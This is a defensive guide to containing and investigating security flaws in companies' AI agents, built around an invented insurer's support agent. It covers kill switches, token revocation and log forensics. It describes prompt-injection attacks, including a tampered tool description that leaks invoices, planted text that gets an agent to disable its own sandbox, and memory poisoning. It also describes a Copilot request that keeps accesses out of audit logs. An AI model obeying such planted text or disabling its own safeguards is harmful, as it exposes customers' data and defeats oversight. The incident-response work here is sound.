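If the insurer kept its agent's logs for 30 days (an invented figure) and the agent had any of the last three flaws, the insurer would hear of the flaw only after its logs from before the fix were gone. A vendor should publicly disclose a flaw soon after fixing it, while customers still have logs to check, unless it has a good reason to wait, such as still repairing related services. Legal deadlines may also require it to tell customers or authorities earlier.

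### The dispute over CVEs for cloud services

The CVE programme's rules changed in 2019 to allow a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act. Under a later revision, vendors should assign one if the flaw could cause significant harm or if someone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Microsoft stresses the first "or", which means a serious flaw should get a CVE even if customers have nothing to install. Google Cloud has also committed to assigning CVEs to critical flaws in such cases, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

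The main objection is that these CVEs waste people's time. Many security teams use CVEs to decide what to patch, and a flaw that the vendor has already fixed gives them another entry to review but nothing to install. Microsoft accepts that some customers don't want these notices and lets customers filter them out. Its notices contain so little information that even an interested customer may not know what to do next. A vendor that publishes every flaw may also look less secure than a competitor that publishes none.

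These are good arguments for better notices and filters, but not for withholding notices. Without a notice, customers don't know they have an exposure window to investigate, and researchers can't easily see whether a vendor keeps making the same mistake. A notice would be much more useful if it gave the dates when the flaw appeared and was fixed, the data an attacker could have reached, and the signs of an attack to look for.

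Deciding which flaws deserve a CVE is harder. If only critical flaws get one, customers may not hear about less severe ones, as happened with a flaw in Microsoft Copilot's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that if a user asked Copilot not to link to the file it summarised, the log would not record the access. This could also happen by accident. Another researcher had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft completed a fix in August 2025 but assigned no CVE because it rated the flaw "important", one level below critical. It told Pistachio's researcher that it had no plans to inform customers.

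Microsoft followed its own policy, but the policy led to a bad result. Companies use audit logs to investigate leaks and as evidence in court, so they needed to know that theirs might be incomplete. For example, anyone checking for EchoLeak would have relied on logs from before this repair. The researcher argued that Microsoft should decide case by case whether customers need to assess the risk. That approach seems right, and it is closer to the programme's rule.

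The critical threshold also depends on who rates the flaw. Varonis called Rogue Agent critical, but its report gives no CVE number for it.

### What customers can still do

Security Point Break (2026) commented that a batch of Microsoft cloud fixes in May patched the platform but not the tenant, which is a customer's own area of a cloud service, with its settings and data. The customer still controls much of what the next attacker could reach.

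Narrowing permissions is the most lasting improvement. Copilot searches with the employee's access rights, so removing access to folders the employee doesn't need also limits what an attacker can get through Copilot. Varonis also advises companies to disconnect apps their assistants don't need. The insurer could restrict its policy connector to returning only the policy linked to the sender's email address. An attacker who forged a policyholder's address might still get that person's details, but not other policyholders'.

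A customer may also be able to keep outsiders' text away from the agent. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations, although Copilot may then miss relevant information. The insurer's support agent has to read outsiders' emails, so it needs tight limits on its tools instead.

The customer should save its own logs on the day of the notice and check that they are complete. Microsoft records Copilot activity automatically if the organisation has auditing switched on. However, those records can silently fail to reach a company's security monitoring if the company hasn't subscribed to the right log feed, according to SANS Institute's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026). The customer could easily mistake the missing records for low activity.

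Finally, the customer can suspend the feature, though this does nothing against a flaw that the vendor has completely fixed. Suspension makes sense if a researcher has published an attack before the fix, if the vendor's answers suggest that the fix is incomplete, or if the agent's memory may contain planted instructions. The insurer could reasonably turn off its agent for a day to check the memory while staff answer the day's emails, about 400 (another invented figure). It would be harder to justify keeping the agent off for weeks just because the vendor was slow to reply.

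## Disabling tools, connectors and whole agents

An administrator can often disable one tool and leave the rest of the agent running, or go as far as stopping every agent in the company. OpenAI advises responders to remove the narrowest risky capability so that useful work can continue. Removing it is enough only if the attacker has no other way to reach the same data.

The table shows the options for the invented insurer's support agent.

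| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running | How fast it acts | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool, such as policy search | New searches | Replies, and the connector's other tools | From the next tool call; a search in progress may finish | Customers whose questions need a look at their policy |
| Disable write actions, here sending replies | Emails to outsiders | Reading of emails and policy records | From the next tool call | Staff, who have to check and send the agent's drafts |
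| Disable the policy connector | All the agent's access to policy records | The mailbox connector, and any access token already issued | From the next tool call | The same customers, and users of any other agent that shares the connector |
| Revoke the credential | Every use of it, including by a thief | The agent and its other connectors | At once or when the token expires, depending on the policy system | Anyone whose software shares the credential |
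| Stop the agent | New conversations | Issued tokens, work already passed to other systems, and other agents with the same flaw | Usually within minutes | Everyone who writes in, about 400 customers a day |
| Stop all agents | Every agent the block covers | Unregistered agents and issued tokens | Minutes if someone has prepared the block, otherwise perhaps hours | Every department that uses agents, possibly including the security team |

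### Choosing a measure that is broad enough

To steal policyholders' details, an attacker has to make the agent read the records and then get the data out. Blocking either step should stop the attack, but blocking access to the records is safer because data can leave in many ways. EchoLeak, for example, didn't need an email-sending tool to get data out.

Even a tool that only looks things up can leak data. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance team whose agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. An attacker changes the tool's description, the text the model is given about when and how to use it. The new description instructs the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next check. The agent then sends the summary to the attacker as part of a routine lookup, which a block on write actions might not catch. If someone may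 have tampered with a connector, disabling all of it is therefore better than guessing which of its tools are safe.

The off switch should also be outside the part that has the flaw. If an attacker can run code in the harness, they can probably undo any setting that the harness enforces. In DeepSeek's harness, for example, planted text could prompt the agent to turn off its own sandbox. In such a case, the insurer should revoke the agent's credentials in the policy system and have the server stopped. A setting in the harness is enough if the flaw affects only one tool.

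For a data leak, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends disabling the affected connector or data source. If an attacker is misusing the agent's tools, it recommends disabling the tools or making them read-only, requiring approval for high-impact actions, and replacing the connectors' credentials. It also advises choosing reversible measures.

Stopping an agent abruptly can do damage of its own. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, give the example of a trading agent that someone shuts down partway through its work, leaving its owner with unhedged positions. They propose four milder steps:

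- have a person approve risky decisions
- let the agent finish its current task but not start another
- withdraw some tools or make them read-only
- move the agent to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but fake results

The evidence for this system is limited. In tests on 1,033 scenarios generated by a language model, it detected nearly all violations but blocked only 58% of attempts. The tests did not measure whether the system disrupted legitimate work. Letting an agent finish its current task is a bad idea after a prompt injection, because the attacker may have set that task.

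The insurer can stop its agent abruptly, since a half-written email does little harm. A company whose agent makes payments or trades should work out beforehand how to leave each kind of task in a safe state.

### Stopping and revoking

OpenAI emphasises that stopping execution and revoking authority are separate operations. They affect different systems. When the insurer stops the agent or disables a connector, the harness stops sending requests. When the insurer revokes a credential, the policy system rejects requests made with that credential.

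Suppose the agent receives a new access token for the policy system at 09:59. The insurer's tokens last 60 minutes (like all the insurer's figures, this one is invented). At 10:00 the duty engineer disables the policy connector in the vendor's console, so the agent can no longer search. The policy system will still accept the token until 10:59, so an attacker who has copied it can keep reading policies for another 59 minutes without using the agent. If the engineer revokes the token at 10:02, the attacker loses access after two minutes instead.

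Revoking the token without stopping the agent leaves a different gap, because the agent can still send out what it has already read. By 10:00 it may have fetched 40 policies and be writing replies, and it uses a separate token for the mailbox.

The engineer should block new tokens before revoking old ones. Many systems issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software exchanges for new access tokens. If the engineer revokes only the access token, anyone with the refresh token can get another within seconds. Disabling the agent's identity or revoking the refresh token prevents this.

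Revocation may also take time to work. Some systems check every token with the service that issued it and reject it as soon as someone revokes it. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If the insurer's policy system works that way, the engineer has to block the agent's account in the policy system itself. Shorter token lifetimes also help, since with 10-minute tokens the attacker in this example would have had less than 10 minutes even without revocation.

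Fixing a flaw does not revoke stolen credentials. In 2025 Citrix fixed a flaw in its NetScaler network devices that could let attackers steal session tokens. SANS's *NewsBites* advised customers to install the update and then run a specific command to end all active sessions, because sessions could resume with their old tokens after a reboot.

In a recent case outside AI, attackers used the software company ConnectWise's application identities to break into customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, according to *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (Zorz, 2026). ConnectWise both suspended the backup service and disabled seven of these identities, according to *ConnectWise Suspends Cloud Backup After Attackers Compromise Microsoft 365 Tenants* (The Hacker News, 2026). Suspending the service alone might have left the attackers with working identities.

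### Microsoft's controls

Microsoft has several controls for disabling agents, and they cover different agents. In Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, administrators can quarantine an agent through an API. They need the agent's ID, its environment's ID, one of three administrator roles, and an access token obtained through a registered application with the right permission. This takes time to set up, so it should be ready before an advisory arrives. Users can still see a quarantined agent but cannot use it. Administrators can also use the API to check whether an agent is quarantined or to release it.

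Microsoft warns that quarantine does not work on Classic Chatbots, an older type. The interface returns "200 OK", the standard code for success, but the chatbot keeps running. A shutdown script that checked only this code would wrongly report that the chatbot had stopped, so someone should try talking to the chatbot to confirm that it has.

Administrators can also block agents through Entra, Microsoft's identity system. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that disabling an agent's identity stops it from signing in or receiving tokens but keeps its record, which investigators may need. To block agents across the organisation, administrators can use three Conditional Access policies, which control who may sign in to what. One blocks agents that use their own identities, another blocks agents that use user accounts, and the third blocks people from signing in to agents.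 These policies require a paid Entra licence.

Both methods block new tokens. Responders should assume that older tokens still work until they expire or someone revokes them.

Microsoft advises trying the policies first in report-only mode, in which Entra records what a policy would have blocked but doesn't block it. This suits a planned change, but during an attack it would leave every agent running. The insurer should create the policies now in report-only mode and study the results, so that in an emergency the engineer only has to switch them on.

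Microsoft warns that a company-wide block may cause existing agents to fail, and that some features may fail silently and lead to helpdesk calls. It lists agents in Security Copilot among the affected products, so the block could disable tools that the responders are using.

The block can also miss agents built with earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. They may have ordinary application identities, which a policy for agent identities would not cover. The inventory should show which agents have application identities of this kind.

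The Microsoft 365 admin centre has a simpler "Block" button, but its effect depends on the product used to build the agent. Blocking an agent built in Copilot Studio applies in Copilot and in other products such as Outlook and Teams. For an agent built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, the block applies only in Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft, so the agent may still be available elsewhere.

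The admin centre can also delete agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder. Responders should avoid this because it permanently destroys the agent's files, which may be evidence. A deleted agent may remain visible for up to 24 hours, although nobody can use it.

### Controls from OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller vendors

Administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can switch off an app, OpenAI's term for a connection to an outside service. In many apps, they can also switch off individual read and write actions. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that the setting "Disable new actions" applies only to actions added later, so a hurried administrator could easily choose it and leave every existing action on. Changing this setting also doesn't revoke the permission on record with the outside service, so someone has to do that separately.

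Requiring approval in chats may also do nothing to stop a workspace agent, which a team builds to carry out tasks. An administrator can make ChatGPT ask before using an app, but this setting applies to ordinary conversations. Workspace agents follow approval rules set by whoever built them.

Administrators can unpublish or delete a workspace agent through a console or an API, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* says they can also suspend one. During an investigation, unpublishing or suspending an agent is better than deleting it. The security overview also describes limiting the values an agent may include in a request, which is a narrower measure than disabling a tool. If the mail app supports such limits, a company could let an agent send email only to the company's staff.

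Anthropic lets organisations set each of a connector's write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Blocking them all makes the connector read-only. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a separate setting controls whether members may skip approval for write tools. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that when this setting is off, Cowork disregards any "always allow" choices members saved earlier. But changing the default approval mode does not affect scheduled tasks or members who have already picked a mode, so the write-tool setting is the better choice for an administrator who needs to stop unapproved changes immediately.

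Owners can also turn off Anthropic's browser agent for the whole organisation, according to *Claude in Chrome admin controls*. Revoking a connector's access may take more work. Anthropic says an owner enables a connector for the organisation, and members then connect their own accounts. A company with 300 users could therefore have 300 separate authorisations to revoke in the outside service.

Smaller vendors offer similar switches. Administrators can disable each connector for the entire organisation, according to Mistral AI's *How do I administrate my team connections*. Rhythms' *Admin Connector Controls* clearly distinguishes disabling a connector from revoking it. Revoking removes the authorisation, so the customer has to authorise the connector from scratch to use it again.

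### The order of work

The insurer's duty engineer would normally work in this order:

1. Save any evidence that a shutdown would destroy.
2. Disable the tool, connector or agent.
3. Block new tokens and revoke existing ones.
4. Try the blocked action to verify that it fails.
5. Record what was done, when, and how to reverse it.

Stopping an agent may destroy evidence such as its working memory, open conversations and unfinished tasks. The engineer should also save the instructions and tool descriptions in use, because an update may overwrite them. Logs stored on another system can wait, unless they are about to expire. If the insurer ran the agent on its own server, the engineer could take a snapshot of the server, including its memory, before shutting it down.

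If data is leaking, or the agent is changing or deleting records, the engineer should disable both connectors before saving evidence. The insurer normally allows five minutes for saving logs. The agent usually handles one or two conversations in that time, but an attacker could send hundreds of emails. Disabling the connectors cuts the agent off from the mailbox and the policy records, and often leaves its working memory intact, so someone can save it before stopping the agent.

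To verify the shutdown, the engineer should try one request that is meant to work and one that is meant to fail. OpenAI recommends testing one permitted item and one restricted item with fresh requests after a policy change. If the insurer has disabled only policy search, the agent should still answer a question about opening hours but fail to retrieve a fake policyholder's record. If both requests fail, the agent may be down, and the engineer can't tell whether the block works.

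The engineer should confirm in the logs that the harness blocked the call, because a refusal written by the model is not enough. As in the shutdown drill, the engineer should also check that the policy system rejects a token saved beforehand.

There may be several ways to start the same agent, and the engineer needs to test each one after disabling it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that people can use in ChatGPT or Slack, and that can also start on a schedule or through an API. A scheduled task may not be due until the following morning, so someone should check then that it has not started.

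Logs can lag behind events. OpenAI's compliance logs for workspace agents include 99% of events within 30 minutes. An empty log at 10:05 is therefore poor evidence that an agent stopped at 10:00, and the engineer should look again after 10:30. The insurer's decision log might read:

> At 10:00 I disabled the policy connector. At 10:01 I disabled the agent's identity in the policy system, and at 10:02 I revoked its token. At 10:04 I tried the saved token, and it was rejected. At 10:06 I asked the agent for a test policy, and the search was blocked. At 10:35 I checked the logs again and found no policy searches after 10:00. Reversing this requires re-enabling the identity, issuing a new token and enabling the connector.

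Switching an agent off does not remove instructions an attacker planted in its memory, so the engineer should not turn it back on just because the tests went well.

### What switching off costs

Suppose staff replies cost the insurer €2,400 a day while the agent is off, or €6 for each of about 400 emails, and a breach would cost €500,000. Both figures are invented. If *p* is the chance of a breach on any given day, switching off pays when the expected loss is greater than the cost of the replies:

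*p* × €500,000 > €2,400, so *p* > 0.48%

A daily chance of 0.48%, or about 1 in 208, is hard to judge. Over 30 days it adds up to 1 − (1 − 0.0048)³⁰, or about 13%, so the insurer can instead judge whether its chance of a breach within a month is higher than that. This seems quite plausible, because the attack has been publicly demonstrated and anyone can write to the mailbox. The insurer cannot simply use an EPSS score for *p*, because EPSS is not specific to one organisation.

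The calculation leaves out several things, most obviously the harm to policyholders. The €500,000 covers only the insurer's own loss, so including the harm to policyholders would lower the threshold.

It also assumes that every breach costs the same. If one breach in ten cost €5 million, more than the other nine combined at €500,000 each, the average would be €950,000 and the threshold would fall to about 0.25%.

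Other omitted factors favour leaving the agent on. Staff also sometimes send letters to the wrong person, so *p* should include only the risk that a shutdown would remove. Customers with urgent claims may suffer while they wait, and overtime becomes more expensive as staff tire.

The most important omission may be the option of disabling only part of the agent. Suppose half of the emails need no policy search, so disabling search alone costs €1,200 a day. Stopping the rest of the agent costs another €1,200 a day, which is worthwhile only if the daily chance of a breach with search off is still above 0.24%. If attackers can exploit the flaw only through policy search, the remaining risk is probably lower than that, and the insurer can keep the rest of the agent running.

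### Asana's MCP server

Sometimes a vendor switches off a connector for all its customers. Asana, which makes project management software, did this in June 2025 because a bug in its MCP server could show users data from other organisations. The server, released a month earlier, let assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot query a company's Asana data, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

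UpGuard (2025) dates the release to 1 May and the discovery of the bug to 4 June. Asana took the server offline and corrected the code. No attacker was involved, and there was no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files.

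The server stayed offline until 17 June. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status updates, shows that the company described the outage as "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Asana notified potentially affected customers the same day. SANS reports that Asana also reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect manually. The reset cut off any connections that dated from before the repair and let customers decide when to start using the server again.

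Asana was right to take the server offline immediately. The feature was optional and only five weeks old, so most customers could probably manage without it, while leaving it on might have exposed more data.

Describing the outage as maintenance is harder to defend. Asana may have needed time to find out which customers the bug affected, but nobody could exploit it while the server was off, so an earlier warning would have carried little risk. Between 4 and 16 June, a customer that kept logs for 30 days would have lost its records for 5 to 16 May.

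The case also shows that an outage can last much longer than the repair. A similar 12-day outage would cost the insurer €28,800 for replies written by staff.

### Fallbacks and unapproved agents

A fallback that works for an afternoon may fail over 12 days. If each reply takes a member of staff 10 minutes, 400 emails a day need about 67 hours of work, or roughly nine people. If the insurer can spare only five, they can answer about 225 a day, and 2,100 emails would be waiting after 12 days. These figures are invented too, but a manager can do the same sum with real ones in a few minutes and put the answer in the inventory.

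The insurer could reduce the backlog by answering urgent claims first and sending everyone else a fixed acknowledgement with a telephone number. If only policy search is disabled, the agent could still draft replies to general questions for staff to check. Staff also need their own logins to the policy system. Staff who have relied on the agent for a year may no longer have a working login or remember how to search for a policy.

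Tired staff may look for another AI tool when theirs is disabled. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. Microsoft is similarly concerned that if agent identities are blocked, developers may build agents with generic application identities, which are harder to recognise. Neither company gives figures, but a clerk with 80 unanswered emails could connect a personal AI assistant to the shared mailbox in a few minutes.

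According to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), such an assistant can get into work applications with a password, an API key or an OAuth grant (permission a user gives one application to access another), even though it is outside the company's agent console. The insurer would then have swapped an agent with a known flaw for one that nobody is monitoring. The shutdown procedure would not cover the new agent, and the insurer might have no logs of what it did.

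Telling staff not to use other tools is necessary but probably not enough. While the agent is off, someone should check each day for new applications with access to the mailbox or policy records. The insurer could also prevent users from granting access to new applications. In Microsoft's system, that restriction also affects ordinary software, so the insurer would need a quick way to approve legitimate requests. Staff would also benefit from reply templates and an approved drafting tool that cannot open the mailbox or the policy system.

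## Finding out whether data was exposed

Once the agent is off, responders can work out what it did while it was vulnerable. The evidence on whether data leaked usually supports a more complicated answer than the yes or no managers will want, because a customer whose record the agent could have opened is in a very different position from one whose address was sent to a stranger.

### Four findings

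An investigation can reach four findings about any piece of data, and each needs its own proof.

| Finding | Proof needed |
|---|---|
| The agent could reach the data | The agent's permissions and connector settings during the exposure window |
| The agent read the data | A log entry that identifies the records a tool or connected system returned |
| The data left the organisation | The content of a message or export, with evidence that it went out and to whom |
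| The evidence cannot settle the matter | A note of which logs are missing, for which dates, and where else the team looked |

The team first establishes what data the agent could access, because this sets the outer limit of the damage. It has to use the permissions that applied at the time, since permissions can change after an attack. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, gives a fictitious example of an intrusion into an employee's account. The investigators saw that the account could modify all the company's data. They then checked the history of permission changes, which showed that an administrator had granted this right eight weeks before the intrusion.

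When an attacker steers an agent, the agent may open a record without exposing it, because the attacker sees only what the agent sends out. If the attacker has stolen the agent's access token, however, they can read records directly from the connected system. In Salesforce's example, a security rule stopped the intruder from exporting a report with 99,660 rows. But the intruder had already run the report on screen, so the blocked export does not prove that the data stayed private.

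For the third finding, data counts as exposed if it reached someone who had no right to it. This excludes the model provider, which receives under contract everything the insurer's agent reads.

### What each source can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the stranger asked for and what the agent wrote | The agent may not have sent what it wrote, and a text search can miss paraphrased or encoded data |
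| Retrieved documents | What material the model received, including planted instructions | The log may name a document without keeping the version the agent read |
| Tool calls | What the agent requested and what came back | They miss anyone who used a stolen token without going through the agent |
| Identity logs | When and from where someone used the agent's credentials | They rarely show which records that person opened |
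| The connected system's own logs | Which records the system returned or changed | The most detailed logs may be optional |
| Network logs | Where data went, when, and how much | Encryption hides the content, and a vendor-run agent's traffic may never cross the customer's network |

The connected system's logs are usually the best place to start, since they cover requests from the agent and from anyone who stole its token. The amount of detail varies a lot. According to Salesforce, only one of its three enhanced log types lists the exact records and fields that someone took through its programming interface. Customers have to switch on storage for that log, and some do not realise this. Without it, they may know that someone queried the contact list but not which contacts the query returned.

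An agent's own audit log can also be less complete than it looks. For each request to Copilot, Microsoft records the files and emails Copilot used, whether each action succeeded, and whether the system detected planted instructions in the material. A "no" in that last field means only that the detector found nothing, and EchoLeak's email was worded to get past such a detector. For agents built in Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft, the audit log includes a conversation's identifier but not its text, which investigators have to get from another Microsoft product.

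People who run an agent on their own computer may have much more evidence. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what OpenClaw leaves on disk by comparing copies of a virtual machine's disk made before and after each action. The richest source was the session transcript, which contains the messages, the tool calls and their results. Deleting the transcript doesn't erase it, because OpenClaw only renames the file and removes it from an index.

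OpenClaw's runtime logs are much easier to lose. When the software starts up, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so a responder who restarts the agent to see whether it still misbehaves could destroy the previous days' logs.

Users' recollections are weak evidence that no data was exposed. Gruber and Hilgert warn that an assistant could finish a harmless task while secretly sending the underlying data elsewhere. The transcript may contain tool calls that the user never saw.

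Logs from ordinary components can fill some of these gaps. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends collecting web server logs and database query logs from everything that interacted with the AI system. But *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating attack investigations, identifies missing log data as one of the main reasons such investigations fail.

### Joining the records

Suppose the insurer's harness gives each conversation an identifier and includes it in every request to the policy system. An investigator who finds a suspicious email can search the policy system's log for that identifier, see which records came back, and then find the reply in the mail log. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time, which becomes guesswork if the agent was handling several emails in the same minute.

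Some connected systems support this directly. Salesforce lets the requesting software choose each request's identifier, so the same value can appear in both systems' logs. One identifier may still not be enough. In the Emma Martin example, the intruder changed 593 contacts in one operation, which the intruder's software split into three requests with different identifiers. An investigator who searched for only one of them would have found at most 200 changes. A second type of identifier, which covers everything done after a single login, connected all three requests.

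Comparing logs can also reveal a stolen token. OpenClaw writes the same identifier for a tool call in its transcript and its runtime log. According to Gruber and Hilgert, a call that appears only in the runtime log suggests that someone tampered with the transcript. The insurer can similarly compare the harness's log with the policy system's. If the policy system answered a request from the agent's account that isn't in the harness's log, someone may have been using the token elsewhere. The insurer should treat every record in that response as disclosed.

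An identifier helps only if investigators can still tell what it refers to. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 cases from an agent in a simulated bank. When the agent made a payment, for example, it cited its source with a label such as "in-3". The researchers asked AI models to read the logs and identify the record the agent had cited.

In 28 cases, the researchers withheld the table linking labels to records, so the correct response was that the evidence did not settle the question. Anthropic's Sonnet model named a source anyway in 26 of them. Those answers were guesses, although 22 were right. Both models the researchers tested did better when they had the table.

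The test was small and covered only one kind of agent, but the problem is serious for investigators. A confident guess can look exactly like a finding, and spot checks may miss it because most guesses are right. If the insurer uses an AI tool to read its logs, it should require the tool to cite the entry that proves each link, and have ordinary software check that the entry exists and contains the identifier.

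### Tracing planted instructions

Investigators also need to know where malicious text came in. Planted instructions can persist in the agent's memory, so investigators should check earlier conversations and saved memories as well as the email the agent was answering at the time.

Finding out whether data was exposed can be laborious even with the source code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation of GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that had produced a report with false information. The agent's log was detailed enough to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, leaving a poisoned document in its knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But the log did not show which of 1,518 function calls in the code had let the document in. Developers often leave such calls out of logs because they did not foresee the attack,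 or because full logging would slow the software or record private data.

Cai and colleagues built a tool that identified the correct entry point in all eight incidents they tested it on, across five applications. It works on agents that follow steps fixed in their code, and they left agents that choose their own steps for future research. The tool also needs the source code, which customers of a commercial vendor usually do not have.

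### Why rerunning the prompt proves little

An investigator who has the stranger's email can send it to a test copy of the agent to see whether the attack works, but the result is poor evidence of what the agent did on a particular day.

Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under conditions they had fixed as far as they could, and OpenClaw still left different traces. Asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. They identify three causes:

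- The model chooses its words and tools partly at random.
- The material it receives along with the request changes as its memory and files change.
- Outside services give different answers at different times.

OpenClaw does not store everything the model received, so an investigator cannot recreate the original conditions exactly.

A few failed reruns are weak evidence that an attack is harmless. If a malicious email works 5% of the time, the chance that 20 reruns all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an investigator could easily mistake a working attack for a harmless one. A rerun that does leak a record shows only that the original run could have leaked one.

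The model's explanation of its behaviour is not reliable proof either. Some leading providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. Investigators can use the explanation to decide where to look, but they have to confirm it against the tool calls and the connected system's logs.

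### The Salesloft Drift breach

The Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025 shows how much investigators can recover from a connected system's logs. Drift is a website chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. Attackers broke into the systems of Drift's owner, Salesloft, obtained the credentials that the chatbot's connector used, and logged in to customers' Salesforce accounts directly. The chatbot's conversations would have shown no sign of the theft, because the attackers did not trick the chatbot or exploit a flaw in a model.

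Google said the campaign may have hit more than 700 companies, according to The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident*. One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which used Salesforce to manage customer support. Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed timeline, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and list the types of data it contains |
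| 13 August | They study how the account stores support cases and run a broad query on them |
| 14 and 16 August | They count records and check how much data they can request before hitting a limit |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | They export the text of the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | They delete the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
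| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift account and begins a broader investigation |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

The export took just over three minutes, too fast for a person to notice and stop. But the attackers had first logged in more than four days earlier, so an alert about a login from an unfamiliar address could have given Cloudflare time to act.

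The attackers deleted the job, which removed the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from residual logs. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, that other victims could do the same because the attackers' deletions did not affect the logs. They also advised victims to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attackers had used. The logs also mattered because anyone who looked only for the big export would have missed the query of 13 August, which returned case data too.

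Cloudflare divided its response into four workstreams:

- **Containing the threat:** cutting off the attackers and working out what they had done.
- **Securing outside services:** disconnecting every other company's software from Salesforce and issuing new credentials.
- **Protecting other systems:** replacing credentials for all its other outside services and accounts, in case the stolen data helped the attackers get into them.
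- **Assessing the effect on customers:** examining the stolen text to find out who was at risk.

The last workstream was necessary because customers sometimes paste passwords or access tokens into support requests. Cloudflare wrote software to search the stolen text for strings that fit the pattern of its own credentials or looked unusually random. The search found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let software use a customer's Cloudflare account. Cloudflare replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity linked to them.

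The search was designed to find Cloudflare's credentials, so it could have missed a customer's password for some other service. Cloudflare therefore told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

Cloudflare found that the text of the support cases had left the company but the attachments had not. It checked this against login records, network logs and data from employees' devices. On 9 August, three days before the first login, the attackers had tried to use a customer's invalid Cloudflare token, and Cloudflare could not determine where they had got it.

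Salesloft revoked the connector's access on 20 August, three days after the export. This stopped the attackers from using the connector again but did not invalidate the passwords and tokens in the stolen text. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August and replaced the 104 tokens between 26 and 29 August. Its customers heard about the theft 16 days after it happened, and until then they had no particular reason to change any other passwords they had shared.

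The first account of who was affected was also too narrow. Salesloft had indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connector and used them to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the platform as potentially compromised. A company that had closed its investigation on 26 August because it did not use Salesforce would have had to reopen it.

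### Counting the insurer's exposure

In the hypothetical example, the insurer's agent handled 18,000 conversations during the 45-day exposure window. The tool-call logs cover only the last 30 days, or 12,000 conversations.

The team starts by comparing the policyholder in each lookup with the person who wrote the email. Some mismatches are legitimate, such as when a broker writes on behalf of a client, so staff check them by hand. That leaves 240 lookups in which the agent opened another customer's record without a good reason. The team then searches the replies and finds 9 that each contain data from a different one of those lookups.

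| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| 9 lookups whose data appears in a reply | The data left the organisation |
| 231 other lookups of another customer's record | The agent read the data, and the team has found no sign that it left |
| 6,000 conversations without tool-call logs | The evidence cannot settle the matter |

The team should use the mail log to confirm that each of the 9 replies went out and to identify its recipient. It should also list the people whose data the replies contained. There may be more or fewer than 9 people, because one reply could include several people's details and two replies could include the same person's.

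The improper reading in the other 231 lookups may itself be a personal data breach, so it would be wrong to call them harmless, though it would also be wrong to call them leaks.

The team also needs to check further before relying on the second half of the finding. The agent may have paraphrased a record, encoded it, or hidden it in an image URL, as happened with EchoLeak. It may also have kept the data in its memory and included it in a later reply to someone else. If the policy system's log shows requests that the harness did not make, a thief may have read records without the agent sending anything.

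The 6,000 unlogged conversations should stay in the last group only if other sources cannot show whether they exposed data. If the mailbox still holds the replies from those 15 days, the team can search all of them for other customers' data. That would replace a guess about emailed disclosures with a count, though it would not reveal every record the agent read. The policy system's logs may go back further than the agent's, and the vendor may have logs too. Even a daily total of the records the agent retrieved would help, because a mass theft should appear as a spike.

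If none of these records has survived, someone may suggest extrapolating. The agent disclosed data in 9 of 12,000 logged conversations, so the same rate would give

9 ÷ 12,000 × 6,000 = 4.5

further disclosures. This number is unsafe to rely on, mainly because it assumes that the first 15 days were like the next 30. They may have been very different. If the researcher published the demonstration only two weeks ago, there may have been no attacks at all in the unlogged period. But if someone discovered the flaw earlier and kept it secret, that person may have used it heavily before anyone was looking.

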